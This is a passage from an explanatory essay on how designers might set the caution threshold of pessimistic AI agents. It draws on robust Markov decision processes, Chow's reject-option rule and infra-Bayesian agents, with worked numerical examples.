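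where w(ν) is the posterior weight of model ν. In the five-model example, κ = 1 gives the novel plan 0.74 and the familiar plan 0.57. With κ = 0.1, the scores are 0.25 and 0.34, so the agent prefers the familiar plan. Splitting a model into identical copies does not change the score, which removes one of the top-β rule's main weaknesses. But the designer must now choose κ. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), step outside their decision theory to discuss how someone might assess parameters of this kind.

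### Sets for a known list of states

Computer scientists have a more direct method for problems with finitely many states. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows the states but not the exact probabilities of moving between them. For each state and action, it keeps a set of possible probabilities, called an ambiguity set, and plans for the worst of them.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, consider a planner that must learn from a fixed data set, as in medicine or agriculture, where experiments can be too slow or expensive. They want an estimate of a plan's return that has at most a chance δ of being too high. A standard approach includes all probabilities within a certain distance of the observed frequencies, where the distance between two lists of probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences. The radius is

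√( (2 / n) × ln( S × A × 2^S / δ ) )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of times the data show the action being taken in that state. With five states, one action, δ = 5% and 100 observations, the radius is 0.40, and the largest possible distance is 2. With 10,000 observations it is 0.04.

A planner with a prior can instead find the smallest radius that covers the required share of the posterior. This gives a Bayesian credible region, which can be much smaller when the prior is informative.

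Petrik and Russell argue that both kinds of set are larger than necessary because they protect the estimate for every possible plan, although the planner will carry out only one. If two outcomes are equally good under that plan, it does not matter which is more likely. The set only needs to contain some probabilities that are at least as bad for the chosen plan as the true ones, so it can leave out the true ones.

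Their algorithm fits the set to the plan's value function, which gives the value of each state. It samples probabilities from the posterior and finds a value that the true one is probably not below. It then builds a small set that includes probabilities giving a value this low, and solves the planning problem. If the solution has a new value function that the set does not cover, the algorithm enlarges the set and tries again. It may never finish, in which case the planner can use credible regions instead.

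One experiment used a single action leading to five states with values from 1 to 5. Petrik and Russell generated 200 data sets of each size and aimed for 95% confidence, so the estimate should have been too high about 5% of the time. It was too high 0% of the time with the standard sets and the credible regions, and 5% of the time with the fitted sets, as intended. In two larger problems, a river-swimming task and the control of a growing population, the estimate was too high 0% of the time with every robust method, so even the fitted sets were too cautious.

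A similar idea could work for whole world-models. The agent would score a policy by the highest value it reaches or exceeds in models that together hold at least a share β of the posterior weight. In the five-model example with β = 0.90, the novel plan scores 0.70, because it is worth at least that much in models with 92% of the weight. The familiar plan scores 0.55, so the agent takes the novel plan.

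This rule adds up the weight of all models that predict a bad outcome, so copies make no difference. It never scores a policy below its pessimistic value at the same β, because the top-β set already holds more than β of the weight. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument still works, since a zero-reward variant with a weight above 1 − β gives a score of 0 to any policy that causes the event. Nobody has proved how such an agent would perform in the long run, and the designer still has to choose β.

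Petrik and Russell's own sets depend on a known list of states and on data on what happens after the same action in the same state. An agent in an unrestricted world has neither. The sets' Bayesian guarantee also holds only on average under the posterior, so the designer has to trust the prior.

Distributionally robust optimization, a related field, plans for the worst probability distribution in a set. Practitioners often choose the set's radius by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, try several radii on the rest, and keep the radius whose decisions do best on the held-back part. This works for a shop deciding how much stock to order, because the shop runs out often enough to learn what that costs.

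Cross-validation cannot set a radius for irreversible harm, because it needs data on failures that the decision-maker survived. If the harm has never occurred, the held-back data can be used to measure the performance lost to caution, but not the harm that caution prevents. Cross-validation would then tend to select a small set, however dangerous the world is.

### A cutoff from the costs of error

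Some classifiers can decline to answer and refer a case to a person. C. K. Chow analyzed this option in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) explains, the best strategy is to decline when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. Suppose an error costs $100 and a referral costs $5:

- If the classifier is 97% sure, the expected cost of an error is $3, so it answers.
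- If it is 90% sure, the expected cost is $10, so it refers the case.

The cutoff is a 5% chance of error, which is the ratio of the two costs. Chow's rule therefore gives a definite number, unlike the axioms of max-min expected utility. It requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that predictions the classifier rates as 97% likely are correct 97% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

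Under Chow's rule, if a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a mentor charges $1 per query, the agent should ask whenever the chance of disaster exceeds one in a trillion. The rule fits the Golden Handcuffs agent more naturally than the top-β agent, because it concerns the total probability of ruin. The Golden Handcuffs agent's cutoff for permanent ruin is 2/(L + 1), so matching it to the cost ratio requires an L of about 2 trillion.

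The formula requires calibrated probabilities, though not an estimate of the true environment's weight. It would take about 3 trillion independent decisions without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate of disaster is below one in a trillion. For an unprecedented event, the agent's probability comes mostly from its prior. Chow's rule also treats each case separately and doesn't account for what the agent could learn from the mentor's answer.

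### Hypotheses that are already sets

Infra-Bayesianism does not select a set of models from a posterior, because its hypotheses can themselves be sets of probability distributions. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the purpose of infra-Bayesianism is to deal with non-realizability.

One hypothesis might be that a coin is fair on even-numbered days, with no claim about odd-numbered days. It includes every distribution that fits this description. The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis and can average across hypotheses in the usual way. The uncertainty within a hypothesis, to which the agent assigns no probabilities, is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Ebtekar and Cohen think a universal prior already lets an agent act under this kind of uncertainty while remaining fully Bayesian.

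When an agent averages across hypotheses, a hypothesis that predicts no reward whatever the agent does cannot affect its choice. With a weight of 5%, for example, the hypothesis adds 0 to every plan's score. In a pessimistic agent's plausible set, a model like this would force a query.

Infra-Bayesian agents also update in their own way. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, A and B, and the agent sees an event that had probability 50% under A and 1% under B. Plan X is now worth 1 under A and 0 under B, while plan Y is worth 0.5 under both. An agent that only looked ahead and assumed the worst would choose Y.

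An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned if the observation had turned out differently. If that is 0.6 under both distributions, the scores are:

| Plan | Score under A | Score under B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.594 | 0.594 |
| Y | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.599 | 0.55 |

The agent chooses X. B is still in the set, but it has little influence on the choice because the observation was so unlikely under B. This method keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made before the observation.

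Cohen and Kosoy compared their approaches in an online exchange in 2020. Cohen thought they had been doing very similar work. Kosoy replied that the approaches were very different, since Cohen used pessimism to avoid traps while assuming realizability, whereas infra-Bayesianism deals with non-realizability and is mostly separate from the problem of traps. Cohen agreed about the results but pointed out that the two methods choose actions in similar ways. Kosoy then suggested that the methods might somehow be merged, since both plan for the worst case.

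In 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented the first proof-of-concept implementation, which handles only problems in which actions do not change the agent's later situation. When the researchers gave the agent a set with one member, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-lever games. The agent also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice.

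Another test gave the agent two levers with unknown and possibly changing chances of a reward. The researchers told it only that the chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second because its worst case is better, and would do so even if the first kept giving rewards more often. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over these ranges would also choose the second lever.

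The last test included a trap. One lever paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe" and "risky" as two possibilities without probabilities, while the Bayesian agents had a prior chance that the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the lever with the highest expected reward:

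| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times higher, because it kept avoiding the better lever.

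The researchers specified all of these sets by hand. They supplied the ranges in the first lever test and described the danger to the agent in the trap test. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do with a suitable set, but not how to find one.

### Stating the choice openly

Chow's rule can at least help explain what a threshold means. A top-β agent leaves less than 1 − β of the weight out of its plausible set. With β = 0.99, it can therefore choose a plan even though models with almost 1% of the weight predict ruin. If those weights are calibrated, taking such a risk to avoid one query makes sense only if ruin is no more than about 100 times as bad as a query.

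A designer who publishes β = 0.99 could also state this ratio, and anyone who thinks ruin would be far worse could object. If ruin is as bad as a billion queries, then by the same reasoning, 1 − β must be about one in a billion. But this threshold is right only if the agent's weights are calibrated for events that have never happened, and none of these fields has a way to check that.
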